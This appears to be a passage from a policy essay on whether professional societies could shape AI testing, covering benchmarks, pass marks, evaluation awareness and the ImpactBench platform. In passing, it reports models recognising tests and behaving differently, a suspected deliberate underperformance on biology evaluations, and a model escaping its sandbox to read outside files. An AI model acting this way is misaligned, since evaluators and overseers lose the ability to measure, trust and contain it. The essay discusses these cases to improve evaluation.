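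A society could have more effect through lawsuits. Lawyers already use medical societies' guidelines to argue about what a careful doctor would have done. If a psychologists' society had published a good test of how chatbots respond to suicidal teenagers, a bereaved family's lawyer could ask why the developer never ran it. That question would be awkward for the developer even if the test were not binding.

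Developers also run tests for the sake of their reputation, which gives the owners of trusted tests some influence. The nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's headline score was 99.9 per cent, but according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, this depended on special software around the model that rival developers couldn't use. With the benchmark's standard software, the score was 62.7 per cent. In *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the Norwegian research institute Simula raises a similar concern that some of Anthropic's headline results depend on internal test set-ups or on configurations that outsiders can't buy. Simula adds that this is common across the industry.

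A society could set standard conditions for a test and publish results obtained under them, as the owner of a benchmark does. It wouldn't need the developer's permission once the model was on sale.

Finally, societies may influence a developer through its own staff, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, and AI researchers' societies are best placed to do so. Li and colleagues found in interviews that even people who had built published benchmarks used other methods in their jobs, which suggests that this influence has limits. These benchmark builders may well have thought the benchmarks worth building, but their employers needed answers about a particular product.

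### Slow committees and short-lived tests

A serious argument against giving societies a larger role is that they move slowly compared with AI developers. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The three societies behind the psychological testing standards have been revising them since 2023.

A test can also become useless soon after its authors finish it. OpenAI has dropped two of its tests of prompt injection, in which hidden instructions in a web page or document are meant to hijack a model, because recent models nearly always pass them. GPT-6 Astra scores 99.99 per cent on one of the tests that OpenAI still uses. OpenAI thinks that HealthBench, little more than a year old, is approaching the point where differences between the best models' scores are mostly noise.

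Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which Bengio and colleagues give as one reason testing before release has become harder. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. A model might behave well on a society's carefully developed questions only because they looked like a test. Psychologists know a lot about people who give the answers they think an examiner wants, but they can't assume that their ways of correcting for this will work on a model.

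Access is another obstacle. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that government agencies and "select AI safety organizations" would test the model. Developers are selective partly for secrecy and partly because testing carries security risks. Anthropic reported that during an outside partner's tests, Mythos 5.1 exploited a weakness in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment meant to contain it, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity, but a society that tested such models would need to secure its computers against them.

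These objections apply mainly to running tests before release. Anyone can test a chatbot after its public release, and the results may still influence customers and the next model. A society could also limit itself to advice that goes out of date slowly, such as a list of unacceptable errors.

### Where outside testing is thin

The outside testers in the table work mostly on cybersecurity, biological threats and misbehaviour by the model itself. OpenAI reports its own tests of how GPT-6 Astra behaves in conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, and with users under 18. Simulated users tried to draw the model into bad replies over a long conversation, and OpenAI measured the share of replies that complied with its policies. But OpenAI wrote the policies as well as the tests. Professional societies of psychologists, paediatricians and suicide-prevention specialists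 could judge whether those policies are right.

A good argument for involving societies is that they could broaden the testing. Even the UK institute, with privileged access and a large technical staff, said its tests of Astra's alignment covered only a small range of bad behaviour.

Another argument is that societies could help settle what conflicting results mean. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra showed slightly worse results than before on one set of biological tasks and slightly better results on a harder set. Sequitur Research found large improvements, SecureBio's results were mixed, and two experts thought the model was weak at coming up with biological threats. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and underperformed, deliberately or not. If he is right, the model is more dangerous than most of these results suggest.

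The four sets of tests may have measured different things, but OpenAI decided what the combined results meant. A panel of microbiologists with no stake in the release could have published its own interpretation of the same results. The panel would have needed help from AI researchers to judge whether the model was performing below its ability.

Pass marks raise a similar legitimacy problem. In Anthropic's exercise with Mythos 5.2, 13 of 16 participants working on a scenario about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the submissions would take 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for submissions made with the earlier Opus 5.5. But no team's report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the company's higher threshold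 for biological risk. Mowshowitz agreed but complained that Anthropic should make clear what result would have reached it. A society could work with other professions to propose a pass mark before the next model arrives, when no release depends on the answer.

The third argument for societies is continuity, and there is good evidence that AI testing lacks it. Li and colleagues point out that the field has no established norms for when to revise or retire a benchmark. Researchers keep citing benchmarks long after conditions have changed, and benchmark makers have no standard way to warn them. Software developers, by contrast, routinely number new versions and announce when old ones are obsolete. OpenAI warns readers not to compare scores across its system cards, because it keeps changing its questions, graders and policies. It has good reasons to improve its tests, but the changes make it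 hard for outsiders to follow a model family's progress over several years.

The psychologists' societies have maintained one set of standards for sixty years. A society could do the same for a small set of AI tests, with dated versions, some secret questions and a public notice when a test stops being informative. It would have to find funding, because a free benchmark brings in no money, unlike a book of standards.

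Societies also have experience of getting specialists to agree. One participant in Li and colleagues' interviews had built a mental health benchmark and found that clinicians struggled to agree on what counted as harm. He needed several group discussions and repeated rounds of marking, which were very hard to schedule. Another participant thought disagreement was a natural part of judging safety because, for example, people in different cultures worry about different stereotypes. A society's panel is a reasonable way to handle disagreement among clinicians about harm, but where views differ between cultures, it might reach agreement only because its members are too alike.

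### ImpactBench and open submission

ImpactBench lets specialists contribute their knowledge without going through a society. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and several other institutions built it as an open platform for testing how AI models affect the people who use them. A clinician, teacher or lawyer can propose a measure without knowing how to build a benchmark. The contributor describes a behaviour, the situation where it occurs, and what a helpful or harmful response would be. They must support the proposal with published research or other evidence.

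Suppose a specialist in eating disorders wants to know whether chatbots praise teenagers for skipping meals. She submits a description of the behaviour and research showing why it is harmful. The platform turns this into a specific measure and writes matching scenarios for a teenager and an adult. It then uses a simulated user and an automated judge, as VERA-MH does, to test whether the chatbot gives such praise. The specialist doesn't need a committee's approval or a contract with a developer, and the platform can run her measure again on each new model.

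Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report that the automated judge agreed with the majority of expert reviewers in 83.3 per cent of the cases they checked. Chance alone would have produced agreement in about half of the cases, so the judge achieved about two-thirds of the possible improvement over chance. It is reliable enough for comparing averages over thousands of conversations, but one disagreement in six is too many for deciding whether a particular reply was dangerous.

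Most of the platform's expertise is also second-hand so far. Its current measures come from benchmarks, and the project's own experts checked only a sample of the measures that a language model drafted. Open submission could change this, but it favours people who already know about the platform and have time to contribute. It may therefore miss busy practitioners, whom a society can reach through its membership list.

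The platform also can't settle disagreements between specialists. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that one group may dispute another's criteria, and ask where appropriate affirmation ends and harmful flattery begins. Two psychologists could submit measures that score the same chatbot reply to an anxious student differently, one rewarding it as reassurance and the other penalising it as flattery. A developer could then cite whichever score looked better, unless a body that both psychologists respected had said which measure to use.
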